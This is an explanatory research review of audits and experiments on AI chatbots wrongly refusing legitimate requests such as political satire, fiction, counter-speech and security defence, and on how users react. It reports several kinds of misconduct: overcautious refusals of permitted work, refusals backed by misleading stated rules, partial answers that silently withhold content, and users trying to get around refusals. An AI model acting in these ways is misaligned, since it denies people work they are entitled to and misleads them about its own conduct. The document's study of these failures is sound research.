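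The survey is more useful as a record of how Weibo users adapt to censorship. They replaced words with others that sound the same, turned text into pictures and hid their real opinion in a comment under a harmless post. They also rated satire as one of the best ways to get past the censors. An AI filter that blocks satire by mistake would remove something these users see as a way around censorship.

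### Why the results differ, and which case a filter resembles

The studies conflict less than they seem to. Posting fell after copyright notices on Twitter, and it fell by about a third in the week after a deletion on Facebook. The studies differ mainly on whether the decline lasts, but Penney counted views of a few sensitive articles, while Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted everything a person posted. Someone who replaced political jokes on Facebook with comments on recipes would have the same total. Facebook users may therefore have returned to their normal level of activity and still have abandoned a subject.

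The consequences differed too, and so did what people could find out about them.

| Situation | What the person knows | What the person may fear |
|---|---|---|
| News of surveillance | That someone may be watching, but not whom or what | Unknown |
| Copyright notice | Which post drew the complaint | A lawsuit or the loss of the account |
| Facebook deletion | Which comment broke the rules | A suspension from posting, at first for a day |
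| AI filter block | That the product won't answer, often not why | Another block, or occasionally an account warning or ban |

A Facebook user whose comment was deleted can post again the next day and see that most comments go through, but someone who avoids an article on dirty bombs never learns whether anyone was watching. This could explain why caution might last longer after surveillance news than after a deletion, though no study here tests it. The Wikipedia readers had no evident reason to fear prosecution, and Penney suspects they worried more broadly about how the authorities might label them.

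Whether people had broken a rule may also matter. The Wikipedia readers had done nothing wrong, so every view that surveillance prevented was a loss of lawful reading. Most of the people in the studies of copyright notices, Facebook deletions and hateful tweets had probably broken a rule. Someone who knows they threatened a stranger can stop making threats and otherwise carry on as before, but someone whose harmless joke is removed has no misconduct to correct and may conclude that the subject itself is forbidden.

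An ordinary AI block works most like a Facebook deletion. If users react to both in the same way, we should expect a wrongly blocked user to be less active for a week or two and then return to the product, but make fewer requests of the kind the filter stopped. The company would see total use recover and might conclude that the block had done no harm.

Facebook differs from a chatbot in that people post for an audience, and much of their self-censorship seems to be about that audience, whereas a chatbot conversation is normally private. Asking a chatbot a question is often closer to looking something up. A novelist who wants to know how a character would build a bomb is much like the Wikipedia readers of 2013, especially if they think the company might keep the question or pass it to the police. If a block comes with a warning that the account is at risk, the copyright notice becomes the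 better comparison, because the user has a reason to be careful with every request.

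## Audits of which kinds of writing AI systems block

The Facebook researchers could count deleted comments but could not say how many were harmless. An audit avoids this problem because researchers choose texts or requests they consider legitimate, send them to an AI system and count how many it blocks. Block rates in these audits vary widely. Models refused to repeat only a few percent of Wikipedia articles on social issues, but they refused a third of requests to criticize the authorities in repressive countries and more than 40% of requests from student defenders for help securing a computer system.

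### How an audit works

Researchers keep the prompts the same except for one detail, so that any difference in the answers comes from that detail or from the system. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) used seven templates, one of which asked for a protest flyer against a particular leader or institution in a given country. (The Board is an independent body, funded by Meta through a trust, that rules on Meta's content decisions.) Its researchers filled each template with four targets in each of ten places and sent every version to each of ten models five times. Of the resulting 14,000 requests, 13,524 got an answer.

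Audits need to send each prompt more than once because a model may refuse it one time and answer it the next. If a model refuses a request one time in five, an audit that sends the request five times will record no refusals about a third of the time. Filter scores can also vary for the same text. Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) found this in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* when they sent one script to OpenAI's moderation filter 100 times, so they ran every generated script through the filter 20 times.

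Auditors then have to decide which answers are refusals. The easiest method is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but this can count other problems as censorship. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles. In the first round GPT-4.1 refused 166 times, and in 103 of those refusals the stated reason was the length of the text. When the researchers later shortened such articles and tried again, some were no longer refused. The Oversight Board built a separate classifier for each of its templates, using 1,090 answers that people had labeled. On 390 other answers, the classifiers agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time.

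The researchers also have to decide in advance which requests a system should fulfill, and this choice is the hardest to defend. The Board relied on international human rights law, which strongly protects political criticism. Other auditors have used film age ratings or the rules of an official competition. A company's own policy may be stricter than any of these standards.

### Political criticism

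The Oversight Board asked AI models for two kinds of critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests when the target was in Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK or the US, which rarely or never punish criticism of the authorities. They refused 34% when the target was in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey, which do punish it. All the requests were in English and came from an Australian internet address. But each flyer request began by mentioning a protest in the place concerned, so a model could have assumed the user was there.

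Because the thousands of answers were about the same few leaders, they were not independent, so the researchers used a statistical model that allows for differences between AI models, places and targets. The estimated odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive countries, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 27. The interval is wide partly because the study compared only five places with five others.

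The average also conceals large differences between models. These are the shares of flyers and limericks that seven of them refused:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

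Three of these models barely show the gap, so companies can evidently build a model without it. When models do have the gap, their explanations for refusing can mislead users. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles all five times. When it refused to write one against Turkey's president, it sometimes cited a rule against targeting any political figure in any country. A user who believed this would conclude that the model would refuse all political flyers, even though it might well have written the next one.

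Repressive laws don't fully explain the pattern. Taiwan protects speech well, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The Board could not determine the cause but thinks training data and company decisions may both play a part. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a separate study in *Nature* that supports the training data explanation. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it said the answer depends on the definition. The study attributes such differences to training text that governments have influenced, though it found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots.

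The Board's figures cover refusals by the models themselves. Its researchers switched off the cloud providers' optional filters and told each model to follow instructions exactly, so a consumer app might block more. They ran the tests in March 2026, and the companies have released newer models since.

An older series of tests suggests that chatbots have become more willing to discuss controversial subjects. For *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2023), the research group The Future of Free Speech asked chatbots for what it calls "soft" hate speech, which may hurt members of a community but does not count as incitement under human rights law. Some prompts asked for the main arguments against letting transgender women compete in women's sports. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts. They also tended to argue one side of an issue but not the other, although the group called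 its evidence for this anecdotal. An article published by FIRE, an American free-speech organization, gives the number of prompts as 268 and says that refusals fell to about 25% when the group repeated the tests, which *That Violates My Policies* (2025) dates to April 2025. The group's later and broader study found that outright refusals had become rare.

Some of the blocking may have been less visible than a refusal. When researchers at Princeton working with The Future of Free Speech asked models for social media posts against a particular view, some models wrote posts in favor of it 22% of the time. An audit that counts only refusals would record these posts as successes.

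Chinese government rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and they prohibit content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model, for example, described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

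The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology cannot explain all of it. Chinese training text cannot explain all of it either, because the Chinese models also refused far more often than the American ones when the questions were in English. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove regulation caused the refusals. If it did, most of these refusals are policy rather than false positives, and a more accurate filter would make the censorship more thorough.

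Because a single audit goes out of date quickly, Dai and colleagues repeat theirs every two weeks, using 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, and publish the results on a website. During the summer of 2025, the systems they tested refused or flagged between 1.2% and 3.9% of the pages, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every subject. They also found changes that OpenAI had not announced. GPT-4.1 began to refuse far more text about Israel in August, and GPT-5 started refusing text about medication abortion in early September. Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion pills at about that time, but the timing alone does not show a connection.

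### Fiction and identity

The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, in which the use of AI was a major issue, prompted the audit of television scripts. Mahomed and colleagues ran 81 real scripts from popular American series through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flagged 69% of them. It flagged half of the scripts rated TV-PG, the mildest rating in the sample, and 71% of those rated TV-14, although OpenAI let 13-year-olds use its products. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new scripts from summaries of 1,392 episodes. The filter flagged 18.6% of GPT-3.5's scripts and 17.2% of GPT-4's.

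The real scripts were much longer, which probably explains part of the difference. They averaged 11,728 words, against fewer than 600 for the generated ones in a pilot test, so they had more room for a fight or an insult. The 69% also overstates how much a user would have lost, because ChatGPT sometimes hid flagged text and sometimes left it visible with an orange warning. The filter's output did not show which would happen. These results are for 2023 systems, and OpenAI has since replaced both the models and the filter.

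The differences between genres may have lasted longer. Violence was the most common reason for a flag. Crime, horror, fantasy, science fiction, thrillers, drama and animation were significantly more likely to trigger the filter, and only mysteries were significantly less likely. Comedy and romance had the lowest average scores, but the animated shows, which included *The Simpsons* and *South Park*, scored high for harassment. Satire of that kind often uses insults as jokes, so a filter that scores insults will have trouble with it. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), professional comedians made a similar complaint about dark and offensive humor.

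Some of the same researchers then asked whose stories the filters block. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five moderation systems on more than 560,000 texts, mostly online comments but also film plots and television summaries. They labeled each text with any of nine identity groups it concerned and treated plots rated PG-13 or milder as acceptable. For each group *i* they then calculated

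suppression of group *i* = (false-positive rate for texts about group *i*) ÷ (false-positive rate for all texts)

A value of 2 means the filter wrongly flags acceptable texts about the group twice as often as acceptable texts in general. Most of the systems had a value of 2 or 3 for at least one group.

Texts about non-Christian religions fared badly with every system, which fit earlier research suggesting that marginalized groups would fare worst. Texts about some dominant groups also fared badly. On the film plots and similar material, a moderation prompt that Anthropic published for its Claude model wrongly flagged about 25% of the texts about men, compared with 8% of all texts. Only texts about Christians and straight people mostly avoided wrongful flags. The reasons for the flags often followed stereotypes: the filters tended to label texts about disability as self-harm, texts about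 sexual orientation as sexual content and texts about non-Christian religions as hate. Political texts were also commonly flagged. In a sample of 50 acceptable online comments that OpenAI's filter had flagged, 42 concerned politics.

The ratios could reflect differences in content rather than a reaction to identity itself, since films about men, for example, may contain more fights. One of the datasets allows a cleaner test because its short phrases differ only in the identity word. On these phrases, OpenAI's filter had a suppression value of 3.6 for LGBT terms and zero for men, women, white people and non-white people. The Claude prompt's highest value was 5.2, for white people. A single identity word can therefore be enough to trigger a filter, but which word does so differs between filters.

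The results for Google's system mean something different because it scores texts for topics such as "Religion & Belief", and a high score there for a film about a mosque is correct. A high score would lead to blocking only if a company using the system chose to block that topic.

### Counter-speech and security work

Some people have to handle harmful material to oppose it, such as a volunteer moderator who wants to rewrite a hateful post so that a discussion can continue without the abuse. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked each of nine models to remove the toxicity from tens of thousands of hateful or offensive English posts while keeping their meaning. The refusal rate varied from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and the collection of posts. The rate includes answers that rewrote the post but added moral advice,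 so outright refusals were probably rarer. Most of the models were small or old, such as GPT-3.5.

The refusals were uneven in this task too. Posts that attacked people for their nationality made up a share of refusals 1.63 times their share of all posts. The figure was 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but only 0.81 for gender and sex. The models also refused the more toxic posts more often, so some of the difference may reflect how harsh the insults were rather than which group they targeted. Therapy raises a similar problem, because clients need to talk about subjects that filters are built to detect. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran transcripts of real sessions through filters from OpenAI, Meta and Google.

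People who defend computer networks have to discuss attacks in the attackers' own vocabulary. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender in an official contest, and the models still refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. The rate depended heavily on the task:

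| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malware | 34.3% |
| Looking for vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading logs | 0% |

These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Campbell and colleagues searched the answers for typical phrases and counted generic advice, such as a suggestion to consult a professional, as a refusal.

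The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of other prompts. The words themselves may not explain this difference, because the students wrote these prompts for different tasks. When the researchers tried to predict refusals from such words and claims of authorization, they did little better than chance. A numerical representation of the whole prompt predicted refusals much better. Replacing one alarming word might therefore help a defender less than expected.

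Explaining the purpose did not help either. The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were on the defending team or had permission, compared with 11.6% of other prompts. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models have learned to associate such claims with attacks because attackers make them too. To test this, they rewrote refused prompts without the claim, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks because, if they rewrote only refused prompts, the rate could not have risen, and the models would probably have answered some of those prompts on a second try without any change.

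All three models date from 2024. Anthropic reports that its newer Mythos 5.1 still helps with security tasks that are harmless or could serve either attack or defense. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* mentions an independent tester that asked Claude Fable 5 biology and cybersecurity questions and got refusals on nearly all of them.

### Standard tests of over-refusal

To compare models, researchers have built standard sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest consists of plainly safe requests that contain ambiguous words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench is a much larger set of harmless prompts that look toxic. FalseReject is newer, and its prompts are designed to be harder for models to recognize as safe.

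*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (September 2026) reported refusal rates for six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An answer counted as a refusal only if two AI judges from different model families agreed. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the XSTest prompts, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject. XSTest has become too easy to be very informative about current models. FalseReject still shows differences between them, but its prompts were chosen to be difficult for models, so 45% is not a realistic refusal rate for ordinary requests.

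The same tests count the filter's blocks separately from the model's refusals, which few audits do. On a difficult part of OR-Bench, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. A user would therefore lose nearly a quarter of the answers to prompts like these, almost three quarters of them because of the classifier. Li and colleagues found the reverse for harmful prompts, where filters accounted for few of the failures, so neither result supports a general rule about which layer is responsible for more errors. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. That can be consistent with the OR-Bench result if the company tested more ordinary requests or left out the classifier's blocks.

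A refusal rate on its own can also make a bad model look good, since a model that answers everything never refuses a harmless request. *RefusalBench* (2026) deals with this by sending 18 models two kinds of biology prompts, harmless ones and "dual-use" ones, which could serve either research or harm. It scores each model as

*J* = (share of dual-use prompts refused) − (share of harmless prompts refused)

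Two models can have the same overall refusal rate but differ in how well they distinguish dual-use prompts from harmless ones. Suppose that each refuses 30% of a test with equal numbers of both kinds. One refuses 30% of each kind, so its *J* is 0, which means that it cannot tell them apart. The other refuses 55% of the dual-use prompts and 5% of the harmless ones, so its *J* is 0.5.

This score counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, though a biologist with a legitimate project might disagree. Blocks can also affect prompts that are not dual-use. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 blocked nearly every question in a test of rare-disease diagnosis, while three other models refused none.

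### Error or policy

A company could answer many of these audits by saying its system worked as intended, and this objection has force. For example, one of the Oversight Board's prompts asked for a satirical limerick "depicting or endorsing violence against" a leader or institution. The Board grouped it with a request to argue that such violence is justified, and the models refused the pair more than 90% of the time. Grok 4 Fast wrote the limerick most often, but only 35% of the time.

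A refusal of this prompt is poor evidence of a false positive, because the prompt invites the model to endorse violence against a real person, which a company may reasonably forbid. The Board itself holds that social media companies should remove posts that incite violence, although it has allowed harsh slogans that it read as rhetoric. There is still a case for calling these refusals mistakes, because political satire has long included cartoonish violence and the Board's researchers would have accepted a poem with even an oblique reference to it, perhaps a limerick in which the mayor falls into one of the city's potholes. Separate prompts for slapstick and endorsement would have been more informative, because few policies would forbid the slapstick.

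Companies can raise similar objections to the other audits.

| Audit | Why the researchers considered the requests legitimate | What a company might reply |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board, flyers | Human rights law protects political criticism | We don't write campaign material about anyone |
| Mahomed and colleagues; Proebsting and colleagues | Age ratings allow the content for teenagers | A rating for a finished show is not a rule for a chatbot |
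| Im and colleagues | The user wants to remove the abuse | A polite version of a hateful claim is still hateful |
| Campbell and colleagues | The users were defenders in an official contest | Our system can't verify that |

The reply to Campbell and colleagues is the most persuasive of these, because an attacker could send the same words. The reply about campaign material is the least persuasive, because most of the models did write flyers against some leaders.

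This objection applies less to comparisons than to totals. Whatever a company thinks of protest flyers, it needs a reason to allow one against King Charles and refuse one against the king of Thailand. It could point out that critics of the Thai king risk prison, and the models' responses often mentioned the user's safety. That reason has some merit, because a request that mentions a protest in Thailand may well come from someone there, but a company that accepted it could publish it as a rule. The same reasoning applies to the phrases in which only the identity word changes. However much rudeness a filter should tolerate, it should treat the same phrase alike for different groups.

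Even with a perfect standard of legitimacy, an audit would not measure how users respond to a refusal. Auditors keep sending their prompts however often a system refuses, which most people would not do. After one refusal, a student in Brisbane who wanted a flyer against the Thai king might try again, write it themselves or drop the idea, and the Board's figures would be the same in each case. The figures also don't show how many people want such a flyer. Campbell and colleagues collected prompts from real users but analyzed each exchange separately, so their figures don't show whether a student who met a refusal asked for help again.

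## Experiments and chat logs on how users react to a refusal

Experiments and chat logs give some evidence of how people react to a refusal. People rate refusals very badly. In chat logs, a refusal also made users less likely to send another message for about half of the models that a researcher could measure precisely.

Neither finding amounts to a chilling effect, because a user can be dissatisfied with a refusal and ask for the same thing again the next day, or leave one chat and open another. Long-term silence means no longer making a certain kind of request for weeks or months, and none of these studies followed people for that long. They also examined refusals in the model's own words, not blocks by a separate filter.

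### How people rate refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the United States each put eight questions to simulated chatbots and rate the answers, 3,840 in all. The questions were neutral, such as a request for examples of comedic satire, but the researchers assigned each one a motive. For the satire question, the motive was either to study the form as a comedy writer or to mock particular groups.

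GPT-4o had written the answers in advance, in five styles. One was a full answer and three were open refusals: a flat one, one with a reason, and one that offered help with a related, safer topic. The researchers call the fifth style partial compliance. It gives general information without useful specifics and does not mention that anything is missing. Participants rated each answer on scales from 1 to 7, with these average results:

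| Style of answer | Satisfaction | Frustration | Willingness to use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Refusal with a safer topic | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by about 3.5 points, while partial compliance lowered it by 1.4. Partial compliance did less than half as much damage as a flat refusal on every positive measure and on frustration. This may be partly because it hides the refusal. A satirist who asks for a speech and gets vague remarks about political humor may not realize that the chatbot held anything back, and could decide that AI is bad at satire and stop asking for it.

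The closest thing to a false positive in this experiment is a refusal to someone with a harmless motive. Adding up the effects that Zheng and colleagues report, average satisfaction with a flat refusal was about 1.7 for participants with a harmless motive and 2.4 for those with a harmful one. They conclude the opposite, that participants with harmful motives reacted more negatively to refusals. Their conclusion relies on a regression meant to separate the effect of the motive from the effect of an inappropriate response. It can't do so, because in this design the motive and the type of response together determine whether the response was appropriate. The averages don't depend on that separation, and they suggest that people mind a wrong refusal somewhat more than a deserved one, although they like both far less than a full answer.

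The participants were playing a role and did not need the answers. Someone with a real deadline might be angrier, or might not mind and just rephrase the question. The participants were also predicting their own behavior when they said, seconds after a disappointing answer, how willing they were to use the chatbot again.

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier and smaller experiment that compared four styles of denial in two studies, one about technical limits and one about policy restrictions. As in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, participants most disliked brief denials without a reason, which they found more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally liked denials that diverted them to something else, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that diversion did no better than a reason.

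Giving a reason for a refusal may also stop helping if refusals are common. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of 18 questions and answers. For some people the chatbot never refused, and for others it refused rarely or often, with or without a reason. Reasons made people more satisfied with rare refusals but not with frequent ones. If the same is true of safety refusals, a good explanation would help a satirist who is blocked once a month but not one who is blocked three times in an afternoon.

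The refusals in that experiment were about missing knowledge, such as a lack of relevant information. Participants were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. When the chatbot refused some questions, participants did not consider its other answers more accurate, so the result does not support a company's hope that users will see refusals as a sign of good judgment.

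### Which answer people prefer

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type their own prompts, so nobody has to play a role. They see answers from two AI models and choose the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 of these single-prompt comparisons. He labeled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted the rest. It distinguished ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morality, from technical ones, which cite a lack of ability or information. It was right 88% of the time on answers it had not seen.

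Normal answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons against normal answers.

In side-by-side comparisons, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by about 21, after adjusting for the models involved, the length of the answers and the other model's response. Neither kind of refusal gives users what they asked for, so the difference between them is more informative than the unsurprising preference for an answer over a refusal. The difference fits Penney's account, in which a moral judgement can put people off even if it carries no penalty. But Pasch did not adjust for the subject of the prompt, and people who ask for a dark joke may care more about getting it than people who ask for today's gold price.

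Pasch also ran the prompts that led to ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool. When the tool flagged a prompt as sensitive, the refusal won 11% of the time and lost 43%. When it did not, the refusal won 7% and lost 55%. Users therefore seem slightly more willing to accept a refusal when the request is plainly risky. Some of this difference may arise because both models are more likely to refuse a risky prompt, which leaves the user no full answer to choose.

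About 70% of the ethical refusals followed prompts that the tool had not flagged, including lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. These are the most likely false positives in the data, though a model's developer may deliberately forbid things that OpenAI's tool allows. Among flagged prompts, refusals won 15% of the time when the prompt was about illegal activity but only 5% when it was flagged for violence. The pothole speech might well fall into the violence category.

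Longer refusals did better. Increasing an ethical refusal's length by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much values vary, raised its chance of winning by 9 points. This is consistent with the experiments, in which people disliked bare refusals most.

These votes record displeasure in an unusual setting. Chatbot Arena users are volunteers who like to compare models, and they usually have another answer on the screen when one model refuses. Pasch therefore cannot say how many would have closed the window if they had received only the refusal.

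### Using chance refusals as an experiment

"Refusal Aversion in the Wild" (*RAW*; Kireyev, 2026) measured whether people leave after a refusal. To test this with an experiment, a company would have to refuse some users at random and, for a fair comparison, answer risky requests that it normally refuses. Outside researchers can't run such an experiment because they can't change a company's model.

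Kireyev instead used the randomness in chatbots' answers, which can lead the same model to refuse a prompt in one chat and answer it in another. For example, two people sent the model Vicuna-13b the same prompt, asking for a violent speech of the kind a gangster might give to his "younger brothers". The model refused one user, who left, and answered the other, who continued the chat.

One such pair proves little, because the first user might have left anyway. A large number of them can show whether refusals make a difference. Kireyev defines the comparison as follows:

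- The treatment, *T*, is 1 if the model's first response is a refusal and 0 if it is not. An AI judge reads the responses and decides.
- The outcome, *Y*, is 1 if the chat has a third message and 0 if it does not. The user's prompt is the first message, the model's response is the second, and the user's next message is the third.
- The effect on those refused is the average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) over the chats in which the model refused. *Y*(1) is what the user did after the refusal, and *Y*(0) is what the same user would have done after an answer.

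The logs contain *Y*(1) for every refused chat but never *Y*(0), so Kireyev had to estimate it from chats in which the model answered a similar prompt. He used two public collections: LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a research website that let people try different models in 2023, and WildChat, from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. His sample has 354,127 chats, but he estimated the effects only for prompts that scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool. Ordinary harmless prompts score close to zero and are rarely refused.

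Kireyev estimated the effect of a refusal by matching refused prompts with answered ones that had a similar embedding and almost the same risk score, then comparing how often the users continued. Each embedding is a list of 1,024 numbers that software computes from a prompt, and prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embedding matters because pairing by risk score alone once matched a request for code to "destroy world" with an exam question about a facial nerve.

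Close matching throws away most of the data. Vicuna-13b refused 537 risky prompts, but only 61 had a close enough partner. Kireyev's main method therefore uses every chat. It needs two predictions for each one:

- *m*, the chance that the user continues if the model answers
- *e*, the chance that the model refuses

The estimate is then

effect = (1/*N*) × [sum over refused chats of (*Y* − *m*) − sum over answered chats of *e*/(1 − *e*) × (*Y* − *m*)]

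where *N* is the number of refused chats. (This version follows Kireyev's worked example. The formula in his main text is for a different quantity, the average effect over all chats.)

The first sum compares what users did after a refusal with the prediction of what they would have done after an answer. The second sum checks that prediction against chats in which the model did answer. If those users continued less often than predicted, the formula corrects the prediction downward. The factor *e*/(1 − *e*) gives the most weight to answered prompts that the model was likely to refuse, because they most resemble the refused ones. Statisticians call this kind of estimator doubly robust because, with enough data, it gives the right result if either *m* or *e* is accurate. It still assumes that no hidden factor influences both the refusal and the user's decision to continue.

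Kireyev works through the calculation for one matched pair. Ten chats with a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo began with the same request for a synopsis of a cartoon episode in which one character hypnotizes another into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and wrote the synopsis once.

1. In one of the refused chats, the user sent nothing more, so *Y* = 0. The predicted chance of continuing after an answer was *m* = 0.293. This chat adds 0 − 0.293 = −0.293 to the total.
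2. In the answered chat, the user also sent nothing more. Here *m* = 0.371 and *e* = 0.497, so the weight is 0.497/0.503, or about 0.99. This chat adds −0.99 × (0 − 0.371), or about +0.37.
3. Together the two chats add about +0.07, so this pair gives no sign that the refusal drove the user away. Both users left.
4. Kireyev adds up all 36,410 chats with this model in the same way and divides by the 5,943 that it refused. The result is −0.134, a loss of 13.4 percentage points.

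The predictions for two identical prompts differ because Kireyev makes each prediction with a model trained on other chats, which stops it from memorizing the result. The predictions are also imperfect, since the chatbot refused this request nine times out of ten but the predicted chance of refusal was about one half.

### How often a refusal ended the chat

Kireyev studied 15 models. Four of them appear in two collections of chats, which makes 19 combinations of model and collection. He excluded six because the estimates were too imprecise, mostly because there were too few refusals. The table shows the other 13. Some WildChat samples contain ordinary traffic, while others consist entirely of prompts with some risk score. The second column is a rough calculation from his published figures.

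| Model and sample | Users expected to continue after an answer | Change after a refusal, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023, risky | 34% | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023, risky | 27% | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| Vicuna-33b, LMSYS | 30% | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024, risky | 31% | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o, ordinary | 18% | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
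| Vicuna-13b, LMSYS | 30% | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
| GPT-4o-mini, risky | 15% | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) |
| Koala-13b, LMSYS | 11% | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) |
| GPT-4o, risky | 10% | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary | 3% | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, risky | 2% | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) |
| Llama-13b, LMSYS | 7% | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, risky | 25% | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) |

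In seven of the 13 cases, a refusal clearly made users less likely to continue, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. Most users would have stopped after one answer anyway, so in relative terms a refusal cut the share who sent a follow-up message by between a quarter and a half.

The other six cases show no clear effect, but they don't rule out harm from refusals. Only about 2% of GPT-4.1-mini's users would have sent another message after an answer, so a refusal could hardly lower that share. For GPT-4o-mini in the risky sample, the true loss could be more than 11 points.

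A simple comparison of refused and answered chats would often have exaggerated the effect of a refusal on whether users continue. Koala-13b's users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points once Kireyev adjusted for the prompts. Models refuse risky prompts more often, and people who send them tend to leave early whatever the response.

Suppose a model gets 100 crude provocations and 100 requests for stories, and refuses 80 of the provocations and 20 of the story requests. Whether or not the model refuses, 10% of the people who send a provocation continue, as do 50% of those who ask for a story. Refusals therefore have no effect on whether people continue. Yet 18% of the refused users continue, compared with 42% of the others, because most of the refused users sent provocations.

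GPT-3.5-turbo is the exception, since its users seem to have continued more often after a refusal. A few persistent people can produce this pattern by sending similar prompts repeatedly, and in this sample 78% of the written messages after a refusal pressed the same request again. The 8-point rise would be statistically significant if every chat came from a different person. When Kireyev allowed for repeat users, the margin of error grew more than sixfold and the rise was no longer distinguishable from zero. When he paired only chats from different users, the rise shrank to about 2 points. These persistent users were trying to get past the refusal, so the result is weak evidence of how an ordinary user reacts to GPT-3.5-turbo.

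Retrying was common with the other models too. Across the 13 cases, 58% of written follow-ups after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, and about 20% tried to get around the refusal. Another 8% complained, compared with 1% after an answer. So a third message doesn't mean the user was content, and Kireyev argues that his estimates understate the loss of satisfied users. But the retries are also evidence against users going silent, because someone who asks again has not given up.

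The length of a refusal may affect users' behavior as well as their ratings. With GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, the drop was 16.6 points after short refusals and 9.6 after long ones. The margins of error overlap, and the model may have given short refusals to different kinds of prompts, but the difference is in the same direction as in Pasch's vote data and the rating experiments.

Six of the seven losses remained statistically significant when a second AI judge decided which responses were refusals, although this check ignored repeat users and so made the estimates look more precise than they were. The seventh loss, for Vicuna-13b, shrank to 1.8 points and could be due to chance. A hidden difference between the prompts is harder to rule out, such as a writing style that provokes refusals and is also more common among people who leave early. For four of the seven losses, that difference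 would have to at least triple the odds of a refusal to explain the result. A weaker difference could explain the other three.

The size of the effect also depends on who is using the model. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points in ordinary traffic and 2.9 in the risky sample. Both collections come from research projects that attract enthusiasts and testers, and the newest model dates from April 2025. A company could apply the method to its own chats, but its users might react differently.

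### From leaving a chat to giving up a subject
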